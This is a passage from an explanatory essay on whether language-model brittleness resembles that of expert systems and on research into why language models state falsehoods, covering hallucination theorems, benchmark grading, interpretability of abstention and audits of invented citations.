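Twenty years later, Jeff Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018), in *Extrapolation in NLP*, showed that the task is easy for a network with a suitable design. On a five-digit version, a plain one-layer network had an average squared error of 0.99 on the odd numbers and almost none on the even ones. Each of four modifications brought the error on the odd numbers below 0.0001. One swapped the codes for 0 and 1, which they called a cheap hack. A more principled one was a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position, so whatever it learns about copying the first digits also applies to the last. They still thought Marcus had found an important problem, which they considered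 endemic in machine learning, because new data often vary in ways that the training data did not.

Current language models also apply the same weights at every position in a text. Marcus's networks did not, and this difference mattered a great deal to the result, so the 1998 experiment is not a proof about current models. Marcus nevertheless told Hoffmann that they have the same weakness, working well on or near their training data and breaking down when a problem is far enough away. But "far enough away" is much vaguer than "contains a digit that was always 0". Without an independent measure of distance, a sceptic can always say that a problem the model failed was far from its training data and that one it solved was near.

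### From brittleness to a stall

None of these writers sets out the full argument from the fate of expert systems to the future of language models. Assembled from their statements, it runs:

1. Expert systems were brittle.
2. Their brittleness is why they stalled.
3. Language models are brittle in the same sense.
4. So scaling language models will stall too.

The argument works only if "brittle" means the same thing throughout, but the usual evidence for each premise concerns something different. For premise 1, the evidence is McCarthy's and concerns narrow scope and unawareness of limits. Premise 2 is doubtful as a general claim, and its best support concerns narrow scope. For premise 3, sceptics mostly cite reworded questions and adversarial inputs, which expert systems rarely encountered.

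Using "brittleness" in only one sense always weakens one of the premises. If it means sensitivity to small changes, premise 1 has almost no support, and a fault that expert systems hardly showed cannot have stopped them. If it means unawareness of limits, premises 1 and 3 are both plausible, but premise 2 has little support outside medicine. Under Mitchell's broad definition, trouble with new situations, premises 1 and 3 are both true. But that definition also covers people, who do worse in unfamiliar situations, so anyone making the argument would need to specify how much worse a system must do before it stalls.

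"Stall" also changes meaning. Expert systems stalled commercially, whereas Marcus mainly forecasts a stall in capability, with more data and computation bringing smaller and smaller improvements. A product's sales don't necessarily follow its technical progress.

Even with the terms defined, the conclusion needs a further premise, that extending the same approach cannot cure the fault. Marcus tried to establish this premise in his 1998 paper without relying on expert systems. He proposed giving networks operations over variables, such as "copy *x*, whatever *x* is". Production rules already work this way, since MYCIN's rule 36 applies to any organism that meets its conditions. A rule-based program for copying digits would have handled the odd numbers. So by Marcus's own diagnosis, expert systems did not have the basic fault of neural networks.

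Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, gives the two kinds of failure separate names. Narrow intelligence performs one task well but does not transfer to others. "Pointillistic" intelligence works in many cases but fails unpredictably in others that look much the same. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, was given a text about six frogs on a log, of which two leave and three join. It correctly continued with a number, but gave seventeen instead of seven. Expert systems fit the description of narrow intelligence much better, while language models are much closer to pointillistic intelligence.

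### The reply from scaling

People who reject the comparison say that language models' errors shrink with scale and have different causes from those of expert systems. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made an influential argument from scale in *The Scaling Hypothesis* in 2020, after OpenAI announced GPT-3, a model 117 times as large as GPT-2. Gwern agreed that small networks learn superficial shortcuts, because shortcuts and memorised examples are the easiest things to learn first. But with enough varied data, Gwern argued, memorising becomes impractical.

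For example, a table of the sums of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries, and one for numbers up to 9,999 has 100 million, but a procedure for adding digits and carrying stays about the same size. At some point, the simplest way to predict the sums in the training text is to do the arithmetic. If Gwern is right, shortcut errors mean that a network or its training data are still too small, and developers can expect many of these errors to disappear as both grow, without writing any rules.

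This is compatible with Marcus's experiment. A sum missing from the training text is still inside Marcus's training space if each of its digits appears in the same position elsewhere in the text. A number with a 1 in a position that has only held 0 is outside it, and training on a billion more even numbers would not change that. The disagreement is over whether the problems people bring to a language model are more like the first case or the second. Training text on the scale of the internet contains at least a few examples of most things, which favours Gwern for everyday questions. Marcus has a better case for problems unlike anything people have written down.

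The bluntest version of the argument from different causes is in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which states that expert systems "did not hallucinate" provided that their facts and rules were correct and their inference engines sound. The claim depends heavily on that proviso. MYCIN gave bad advice on cholera using rules that were good enough for the cases their authors had in mind. A more defensible contrast is that someone could trace MYCIN's bad advice to particular rules and change them. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) attributes the difference to tacit knowledge, which experts could not put into rules.

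### Five tests

Each of the three senses of brittleness can be tested separately. Adversarial inputs need a fourth test because people search for them deliberately, so they show that a failure exists but not how often an ordinary user would encounter it. The fifth test is how the systems respond to further investment, and it is the only one that directly tests the forecast of a stall.

| Test | What "the same fault" predicts | What "a different fault" predicts |
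|---|---|---|
| Scope | A model works in one domain, and moving it to another takes about as much work as building a new one | One model works in many unrelated domains |
| Unawareness of limits | The model answers questions beyond its knowledge as confidently as any others, and training does not change this | Its confidence is lower when it is wrong, and training can make it abstain more often in those cases |
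| Small changes | Scores fall sharply when someone rewords or renumbers a problem, in newer models as well as older ones | The falls are small, or shrink as models improve |
| Adversarial inputs | Each repair covers only the inputs that people have already found, and new ones stay easy to find | New ones become harder and more expensive to find |
| Further investment | Error rates on new problems level off despite more spending | Error rates on new problems keep falling |

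The test of whether language models are unaware of their limits gives the closest comparison with expert systems, because McCarthy described the same failure in MYCIN. The test of small changes is less direct. A bad result would show that language models are brittle, but not that they are brittle in the same way as expert systems were.

Smith's article shows how easily a test of small changes can mislead. He asked Google's Gemini 3 for a picture of a possum with five labelled body parts, and the labels were right. When he asked for six, they were badly wrong. Smith suspected that Google had trained the model on the five-part request, which he had published earlier. But when he tried the original request again, it failed too. A language model's output is usually partly random, so a right answer followed by a wrong one may be due to chance rather than the change in the question. If a model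 gets each version right 70% of the time, that sequence will occur in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of attempts, even if the change has no effect. A perturbation test needs many problems, or many runs of each, before a lower score is good evidence that the change matters.

Lists of embarrassing failures are also a poor guide to the effect of further investment. The blogger Scott Alexander reran prompts that Marcus had used to show GPT-2 and GPT-3 failing, and reported in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* that a later model got most of them right. Alexander admitted that this did not prove Marcus wrong. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, would start a new conversation if a user said "Hello" in the middle of an hour-long one. Its programmers could have fixed that, but ELIZA would still have been a very limited program. Marcus accepted, in a reply quoted by Astral Codex Ten (2022), that the probability of a correct answer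 had gone up for any given example.

Both sides can therefore expect old examples to stop working as objections. To test one position against the other, researchers have to measure error rates on problems written after a model was trained, and compare models that differ in scale, not just in release date.

The test of scope needs no further research. MYCIN, which recommended treatments for infections, and XCON, which checked computer orders, could not do each other's work. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) describes expert systems as highly specialised reasoning machines. A single language model can draft a legal argument, write code and compose a poem with the same parameters. Gwern was already listing arithmetic, translation and anagrams among the abilities of GPT-3, which had no special training for any of them. Wide scope does not make a model reliable.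 Lenat and Marcus mention lawyers who were sanctioned for citing six nonexistent cases that ChatGPT had supplied. A sceptic could also object that the model never leaves its domain, since its training text includes plenty of law and poetry, but that domain covers most of what people write about, so it is not narrow. Language models therefore do not share expert systems' narrow scope, and the argument for a stall loses the sense of "brittle" in which its second premise had the most support.

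## Finding out why language models state falsehoods

A language model that gives a false birthday may never have learned the right one, or it may have learned it and failed to use it. Its training may also have rewarded a guess more than "I don't know". The cause matters to the comparison with expert systems. MYCIN could not detect its limits because nothing in the program represented them. If language models err for other reasons, their developers may have remedies that MYCIN's builders lacked.

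The most detailed explanation comes from three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) distinguish pretraining, which teaches a model to predict text and produces a base model, from post-training, which includes all later training. They argue that pretraining creates a tendency to produce falsehoods, and that post-training fails to remove it because of the way developers grade their models.

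The first example in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" is a question about Adam Kalai, who co-wrote the paper. He and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for his birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, because Kalai was born in the autumn.

### Generating statements and sorting them

Language models repeat some errors from their training text. But Kalai and colleagues proved that a base model will produce certain falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text is true. They proved this by comparing writing text with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones.

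In the sorting test, half the statements are true and come from the same source as the training text. The other half are false, picked at random from all the plausible falsehoods. Any language model can serve as a sorter, because it gives every statement a probability. The sorter accepts a statement if that probability is above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of plausible falsehoods, and otherwise rejects it. If *V* is the number of valid statements, then

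error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − *V*/*E* − δ

The term *V*/*E* is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and those statements' share of real text.

Suppose the real text consists of one birthday statement for each of 100 people, all equally common. With 365 possible dates, there are 100 true statements and 36,400 false ones. A model has learned 80 of the birthdays. For each of the other 20 people, it spreads that person's 1% of the probability evenly over all 365 dates. Each date then gets about 0.0000274, just under the threshold of 1/36,400, or 0.0000275. The sorter therefore rejects the true statements about those 20 people, which are 20% of the true half of the test and 10% of the whole. By the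 theorem, at least 2 × 10% − 100/36,400, or 19.7%, of the statements the model generates must be false. The actual figure is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%.

The proof deals separately with the sorter's two kinds of mistake. A falsehood that the sorter wrongly accepts counts for 1/(2*E*) in the sorting test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/*E*, more than twice that. The sorter wrongly rejects true statements when the model gives them too little probability. If δ is small, the model still puts about as much probability on all the rejected statements together as they have in real text. Very little of that probability can go to the true ones, so nearly all of it goes to falsehoods.

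Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the accepted statements make up 80% of real text and the model gives them only 70%, raising the probabilities of all these statements by the same factor would reduce the training penalty, so training pushes the model to raise them. None of this depends on models writing one token at a time, which people often blame for hallucination. The theorem applies to any system that closely fits the distribution of text.

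### Facts that appear only once

The theorem is useful only if we can estimate how often the sorter would fail. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, two of the same researchers, Kalai and Vempala (2023), had already found a way to do this for arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from a rule. Their example is a sentence about a woman named Alexa Wilkins who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A model that predicts text well should assign such a sentence a fairly high probability, since people write many like it. But if the model makes one up, it is almost certainly false.

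The estimate relies on a method that Alan Turing devised for judging how much of a population a sample has missed. If you remove one mention at random from a large collection of birthday mentions, and that person's birthday appears nowhere else in the collection, then the mention would have been new to anyone who had read only the rest. The share of mentions that state a fact found nowhere else in the collection is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next mention will state a fact the model has never seen.

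If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The 20% estimates how often a question will concern someone whose birthday was not in the text at all, and a guess about such a person has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The model may have memorised the birthdays it saw once, so those are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong.

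The "about" covers some correction terms. In the 2025 version, which adds prompts and abstentions to the earlier theorem, the bound is

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

with at least 99% probability. Here *s* is the share of facts that appear once, *E* is now the number of wrong answers to each question (364 for a birthday), and *N* is the number of training examples. With a billion examples, an *s* of 20% and no miscalibration, the bound is 18.9%. With a million it is only 7.7%, and with a thousand it is below zero and so rules nothing out. The result is about very large bodies of text, which is what developers use.

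The same reasoning explains why models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong. Nearly all capitals appear many times in the training data, so *s* is close to zero. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of the paper in Nature, reports that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirmed the link between hallucination, facts seen once and calibration.

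### What the theorem leaves out

The rare-fact bound assumes that facts are independent, so that knowing some does not help with the rest. Real facts are often less arbitrary. For example, a model that has never seen a person's nationality can make a good guess from the name. The 2023 theorem also assumed that all unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) notes that Kalai and Vempala also considered a weaker condition, which lets some be more likely than the average by a limited factor.

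More seriously, the theorem doesn't explain some of the most notorious hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala pointed out that the title of a published article usually appears in several places, such as the author's web page, library indexes and other papers' reference lists, so statistics don't force a model to invent references. Something else must have caused ChatGPT to cite a nonexistent article to a physician in Lenat and Marcus's example. Kalai and Vempala suggested limited capacity as a cause, since a network has to store a great deal besides titles and may store them badly.

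Poor representation causes other errors too. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The word's spelling is not a rare fact, but the model receives the word as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning at length, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. Better methods can remove this kind of error without any new facts.

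Kalai and colleagues list further causes that their rare-fact bound does not cover, including false training text and questions unlike any the model has seen. A cautious reading is that the bound explains one large class of errors in base models, which hardly anyone uses as assistants.

### Whether abstention escapes the theorem

Despite their paper's title, Kalai and Vempala warned against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. A program that answered only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the later research, argues that models will never reach 100% accuracy, because some questions have no available answer, but that they can avoid hallucinating by abstaining.

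The program with the database does not contradict the theorem, because it is a very bad predictor of text. It gives "I don't know" far more probability than the phrase has in ordinary writing, so δ is large. Adding more admissions of ignorance to the training text would not have the same effect. The 2025 theorem already allows for such admissions, and a base model learns to abstain about as often as the text does. Part of the difficulty is presumably that a writer's "I don't know" depends on what the writer knows, which is a poor guide to what the model has learned.

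Calibration has two meanings here. In the theorem, it means matching the probabilities of real text, and a model that abstains whenever its confidence is low cannot be calibrated in this sense. In the ordinary sense, it means that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. A model can be well calibrated in the ordinary sense and never state a falsehood as fact if it withholds low-confidence answers.

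The best-known evidence on how post-training affects calibration in the ordinary sense is a pair of charts from OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which Kalai and Vempala reprint. On multiple-choice questions, the probability that the base model gave to an option closely matched how often that option was right. The match was clearly worse after reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for good answers. Kalai and Vempala take this as consistent with their theory, since post-training also reduced hallucination. The charts support the theory only loosely, because choosing between A, B, C and D is very different from writing freely. They are better evidence that the base model had useful information about its chances of being right, and that post-training made that information less reliable.

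Later models could also be badly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues report that in mid-2025 most models had a calibration error above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. All the models scored below 30%, so most of that error must have been overconfidence. Kalai and colleagues add that a low calibration error would not prove a model truthful, because a model that got every answer wrong and gave each one 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

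### Why grading rewards guesses

Post-trained models could abstain more often than they do, and Kalai and colleagues blame the benchmarks that developers use to compare models. Most of these benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that has no information about someone's birthday still has a 1 in 365 chance of being right if it gives a random date, so guessing scores slightly higher on average than abstaining. Students learn to guess for the same reason when exams don't penalize wrong answers.

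"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten influential benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" might get 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing factual errors gets 5 or 6.

Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. In the tests by Kalai and colleagues, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model, although it produced almost four times as many falsehoods.

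The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question and to penalise mistakes accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). If the model's chance of being right is *c*, an answer is worth on average

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *c* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75 a mistake costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints this as 2.) An answer with a 60% chance of being right is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain. Under ordinary grading the same answer is worth +0.6.

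| Threshold *t* | Cost of a mistake | Average value of an answer held at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some national exams use them. The new suggestion is to tell the model the penalty in the main benchmarks, not only in special hallucination tests that few people look at. The right level of caution depends on the use, since a wrong guess about an acronym matters much less than one about how many people a lift can carry.

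The Nature paper tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, together with a simple method for reducing hallucination, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the method lowered every model's accuracy (GPT-5's fell from 49% to 42%), so a developer seeking a high score would reject it. When the question stated a penalty of 1, the method raised every model's score, and GPT-5's went from 0.18 to 0.30.

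All four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but they were still strongly overconfident. Without the consistency check, each scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that answered "I don't know" to everything would have scored higher.

GPT-5-mini's results suggest that it tended to abstain on questions it would have got wrong. When told to make its best guess, its abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, while its accuracy rose by 5.8 percentage points and its error rate by 55.9. If its other answers stayed much the same, only about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of those it had given voluntarily. A model with no information about its own limits would have been about equally accurate on both sets.

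The argument from grading explains the incentives persuasively, but the evidence that grading causes hallucination is indirect. These experiments did not compare a model trained under ordinary grading with an otherwise identical one trained under stated penalties. OpenAI also released GPT-5-mini even though it scored below o4-mini on SimpleQA, so developers can resist the incentive. As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely state a threshold, and a model that behaves well when the penalty is stated may not do so in ordinary conversation.

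### Looking inside the models

Researchers can also examine what happens inside the network when a model answers or abstains. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes such work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how some features strengthen or suppress others.

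The researchers found that this model declines to answer by default. A group of "can't answer" features is active whenever a user asks something. If the question is about someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features also become active and suppress the default, so the model answers. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name unfamiliar to the model, nothing suppressed the default and the model declined. When they switched on the "known answer" features while asking about Batkin, the model quite consistently replied that he plays chess.

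The same mistake can happen without interference, because recognising a name is only rough evidence of knowing a particular fact about the person. If a name is familiar but the model has learned little else about the person, the "known entity" features may still suppress the default, and the model produces a plausible guess. For example, when asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper in the right field that he did not write.

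These results come from one small model, and Anthropic cautions that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short questions. Still, the experiment with Batkin is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the features changed the answer.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the same decision in ten open models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. Some questions had no definite answer, and others came with a passage that lacked the necessary information. Just before each model wrote its first word, they compared the score of its most likely way to begin an answer with the score of its most likely way to begin an abstention. The higher score correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain 97.6% of the time.

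The difference between the two scores also helped predict whether a question could be answered. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the leaning towards answering was stronger for the answerable one about 81% of the time. Still, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, with a range from 11% to 41%. Nguyen and colleagues found that parts of the network in earlier layers strengthened this leaning and parts in later layers weakened it, though often not enough to reverse it. A small program that they trained on the activity of these parts was right about whether to answer 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own scores were.

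Claude 3.5 Haiku declined by default, while in these models the signal to answer came first. The models and methods differed, so language models may not all share the same arrangement. But in both cases the network contained a signal against answering, and the model sometimes answered despite it.

### Having the facts and failing to use them

The failures described so far mostly involve missing information, which is a common problem. *HACK* (2025) reports that the models it tested failed on every attempt to correctly answer about 30% of the questions in the trivia benchmark TriviaQA and about 62% of those in another benchmark, Natural Questions. But models also make false statements about things they can get right when asked separately.

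*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) introduces TrapQA, a benchmark built to separate the two. In its main part, a model reads a description that fits two similar scientists, plus one fact that rules out one of them, and has to pick the other. For instance, the description might fit both Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, and the added fact might be that this physicist did not formulate special relativity. A model may choose Einstein anyway, because he is strongly associated with relativity.

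For each of the 2,925 questions, Hu and colleagues also asked two separate questions about the deciding fact, one for each scientist. If a model answered both correctly and still chose the wrong scientist, it probably didn't fail because it lacked the fact. In the table, "low" and "high" refer to how much reasoning the model does before answering.

| Model | Wrong choices | Wrong choices when it knew both facts | Share of all wrong choices made while knowing both facts |
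|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 2.6% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 6.0% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.5% | 2.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.1% | 2.6% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 7.9% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 6.2% | 53.0% |

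Although Gemini has the highest share in the last column, it had the lowest error rate. It was also used to help write the questions, however. Its share is high because it had learned both facts for about 97% of the questions, so few of its mistakes could come from not having learned a fact. Learning the facts helped every model a great deal, but it didn't always prevent mistakes.

When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in front of the models, the models made no errors in six of the eight settings and had an error rate of 3.4% in the worst. The models could therefore compare two sets of facts, but they had difficulty recalling the right fact when a stronger association competed with it. For Claude and DeepSeek, more reasoning before the answer removed most of the errors.

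Hu and colleagues explain this by how often associations appear in the training text, though they could not inspect that text. One of their checks also counts against the simplest version of this explanation, since models made fewer mistakes when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two. The researchers conclude that the misleading associations are more specific, such as those between a person and a particular award or institution.

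Some of these errors look more like bad reasoning than invention. A second part of TrapQA asks for practical decisions, modelled on the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. Error rates on these 500 questions ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek without reasoning. The questions involve no obscure facts, so the rare-fact theorem does not apply to them. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) separates the causes of error in mathematics problems by removing the story and giving the model only the chain of sums. If a model completes the sums but fails the original problem, arithmetic was not the cause of the failure.

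Whether to call these errors hallucinations is a matter of definition, but it affects the remedy. A confidence threshold works only if the model is unsure when it is wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that models can be wrong without guessing, because they also repeat common human misconceptions. If a model is 95% confident in a misconception, its answer will pass a 90% threshold. Models were often confident in their wrong answers on TrapQA too. Hu and colleagues tried several standard ways of detecting these errors without outside evidence in a small open model, and none worked well. The benchmark also made models choose between two names, so it does not show how often they would have abstained if allowed.

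### Comparison with MYCIN's advice on cholera

MYCIN's advice to treat cholera with tetracycline alone looked exactly like the program's good advice, and this is the resemblance to a hallucination that matters most to a user. A closer similarity is that MYCIN stopped when given an unfamiliar bacterium but gave bad advice about a familiar one, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to answer about an unfamiliar name but could invent something about a familiar one. Both systems relied on recognising a name, which did not reliably show whether they had enough information to answer.

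The two errors had different causes. MYCIN's rules would have led from the facts the user had entered to tetracycline every time, so it was not guessing. The knowledge it lacked was not rare either. Medical writing repeatedly mentions fluid loss in cholera, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a base model to get it wrong. A language model could still make MYCIN's mistake, but the more likely reason would be that it failed to use what it had learned, as in TrapQA.

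Language models also differ from expert systems in containing some information about how likely they are to be right. GPT-5-mini's choice of when to abstain and the scores that Nguyen and colleagues measured both reflect this information, and developers can train a model to make more use of it. MYCIN's certainty factors did not measure how likely it was to be right. To give it the same ability, its builders would first have had to write down where their rules stopped being reliable.

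## Measuring how often language models state falsehoods

A hallucination rate of 28% can mean that 28% of a model's answers are false. It can also mean that, of the questions the model does not answer correctly, it gives a false answer to 28% and declines to answer most of the rest. News reports often quote the rate without saying which measure they are using, even though the two can rank the same models in opposite orders.

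Two hypothetical models are each asked the same 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right, gives false answers to 48% of the other 40, and responds "I don't know" to the rest. Model B gets 30 right and gives false answers to 28% of the other 70.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 30 |
| Share of the remaining questions answered falsely | 48% | 28% |
| False answers | about 19 | about 20 |
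| "I don't know" | about 21 | about 50 |
| Share of all answers given that are false | 24% | 40% |

Models A and B produce about the same number of falsehoods, but A gives twice as many right answers, so an answer from B is more likely to be false. Someone who compared only the 48% and the 28% would still choose B.

The most useful way to judge how unaware a model is of its limits is still to take the questions it failed to answer correctly and measure how often it gave a false answer instead of abstaining. This figure is a poor guide to how many falsehoods a user will encounter, since that also depends on how much the model knows.

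### OpenAI's reasoning models in April 2025

One of the most widely reported signs that newer models could be worse came from PersonQA, OpenAI's internal set of questions about people, based on publicly available facts. In April 2025, OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* compared two new reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, with an older one called o1. Willison (2025) reproduced the results:

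| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

The hallucination rate for o3 was double o1's, and the rate for o4-mini was triple o1's. The system card defines the rate only as "how often the model hallucinated", and Willison could find no further details of the test. Accuracy and hallucination rate do not add up to 100% for any of the models, so they cannot both be shares of the answers given. Both are probably shares of all questions, and the remainder, shown in the added last column, is probably mostly abstentions.

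If so, o3 answered more questions correctly than o1, but was much less likely to decline when it did not have the right answer. Out of every 100 questions, it failed to answer 41 correctly and gave false answers to 33 of those, or 80%. The rate was 30% for o1 and 75% for the smaller o4-mini, which also answered fewer questions correctly.

More reasoning helped some models on TrapQA, where they had usually learned the relevant facts. But if a person's birthday was never in the training text, more reasoning will not produce the date, and it may produce a more convincing guess.

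### AA-Omniscience

PersonQA was one company's private test of its own models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, produces AA-Omniscience, the benchmark that now allows the widest comparison between developers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The researchers used GPT-5 to write questions from authoritative sources, then kept those that were hard enough for current models and had a single short answer.

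Models answer without web search or other tools, under instructions that admitting not knowing is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about the heat content of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, the correct answer is 24.8, "25" counts as partially correct, and "28.0" is incorrect.

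With *c* correct answers, *p* partially correct, *i* incorrect and *a* abstentions, the benchmark's hallucination rate is

*i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

Model B looked better than model A on this measure. The benchmark also has an overall index, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so each mistake cancels out one correct answer.

When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. A program that abstained on every question would have come fourth. Google's Gemini 3 Pro appeared in the same month and took the lead with an index of 13. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, its accuracy was 14 points above the previous best. The number of false answers per 100 questions follows from the published figures:

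| Model, November 2025 | Right | False | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53 | about 40 | about 85% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39 | about 49 | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 39 | about 39 | 64% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | about 31 | about 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | about 22 | 26% |

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest hallucination rate in the table but also the best index, because it answered far more questions correctly than the others. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, but it gave more false answers than correct ones. Jackson and colleagues found that, among models with public parameter counts, larger ones were clearly more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

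These rates do not describe everyday use, because the researchers chose questions that only an expert would be likely to answer and left out the easy ones that make up much of what people ask. The grading is also strict, and it counts some replies as incorrect that few people would call hallucinations. In one example given to the grading model, the right answer is version 1.5.0 of a piece of software, and the reply "1.5" is marked incorrect.

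### Longer conversations and web search

People often use models for several rounds of conversation and let them search the web. In a long conversation, a model may treat its own earlier mistake as established and build on it. *HalluHard* (2026) introduced a test closer to this kind of use, with 950 conversations about law, medicine, research and coding. The test counts a claim as a hallucination if the reference given for it fails or the source does not support it.

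Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models when the benchmark appeared in February 2026, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and in more than 30% with it. Search can keep a model from inventing a court case by supplying a real one, but the model may then misstate what the court decided. The hallucination rate also depended on the type of material, the amount of reasoning and how far the conversation had gone.

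The 60% can't be compared with the 49% for Claude 4.1 Opus on AA-Omniscience because the two benchmarks use different denominators. It is still a reason not to assume that a model that handles short questions well will be equally reliable in a long discussion. However, HalluHard is designed to be difficult, and Anthropic has since released several stronger models.

### Invented references in published papers

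An invented reference is one of the easiest hallucinations to check. In *GhostCite* (2026), 13 models invented between 14% and 95% of the references they supplied. The rate rose with publication date, from 28% for works dated 2000 to 99% for works dated 2025. The models repeatedly cited famous titles correctly and more often made up obscure ones. This pattern fits the rare-fact theorem, since a recent paper has had little time to be cited and may have come out after the model's training data ended.

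Far fewer invented references appear in published papers. The same study extracted 2.2 million references from 56,381 papers at eight leading computer science conferences between 2020 and 2025. It flagged 2,530 as possible problems, or about 0.1%.

The largest audit so far, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives: arXiv (physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology), SSRN (social sciences and law) and PubMed Central (medical and biological journal articles). The researchers first looked for each title in two large databases, which contained 95.1% of them. They then used a language model to remove items that were not academic references, such as news stories, and to correct titles that software had extracted badly. That left 1.54% without a match, which they looked for on Google Scholar.

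Some genuine references also fail such a check, because they contain typing errors or because no database lists the work. The share of unmatched references had been stable until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so Zhao and colleagues treated that level as ordinary error and counted only the excess as hallucinations.

By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. The researchers assumed that the trend would continue until December and estimated a total of 146,932 invented references in these archives for 2025.

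The evidence linking unmatched references to language models is indirect, because nobody recorded where each reference came from. But the timing fits, and unmatched references were more common in fields and individual papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing. The estimate is probably too low as a count of all false citations, because it includes only titles that do not exist and leaves out real papers cited for claims they do not contain.

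Most of the increase came from papers with a few invented references among many real ones, not from a few careless authors. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. Invented references are harder to notice when most of the others are real.

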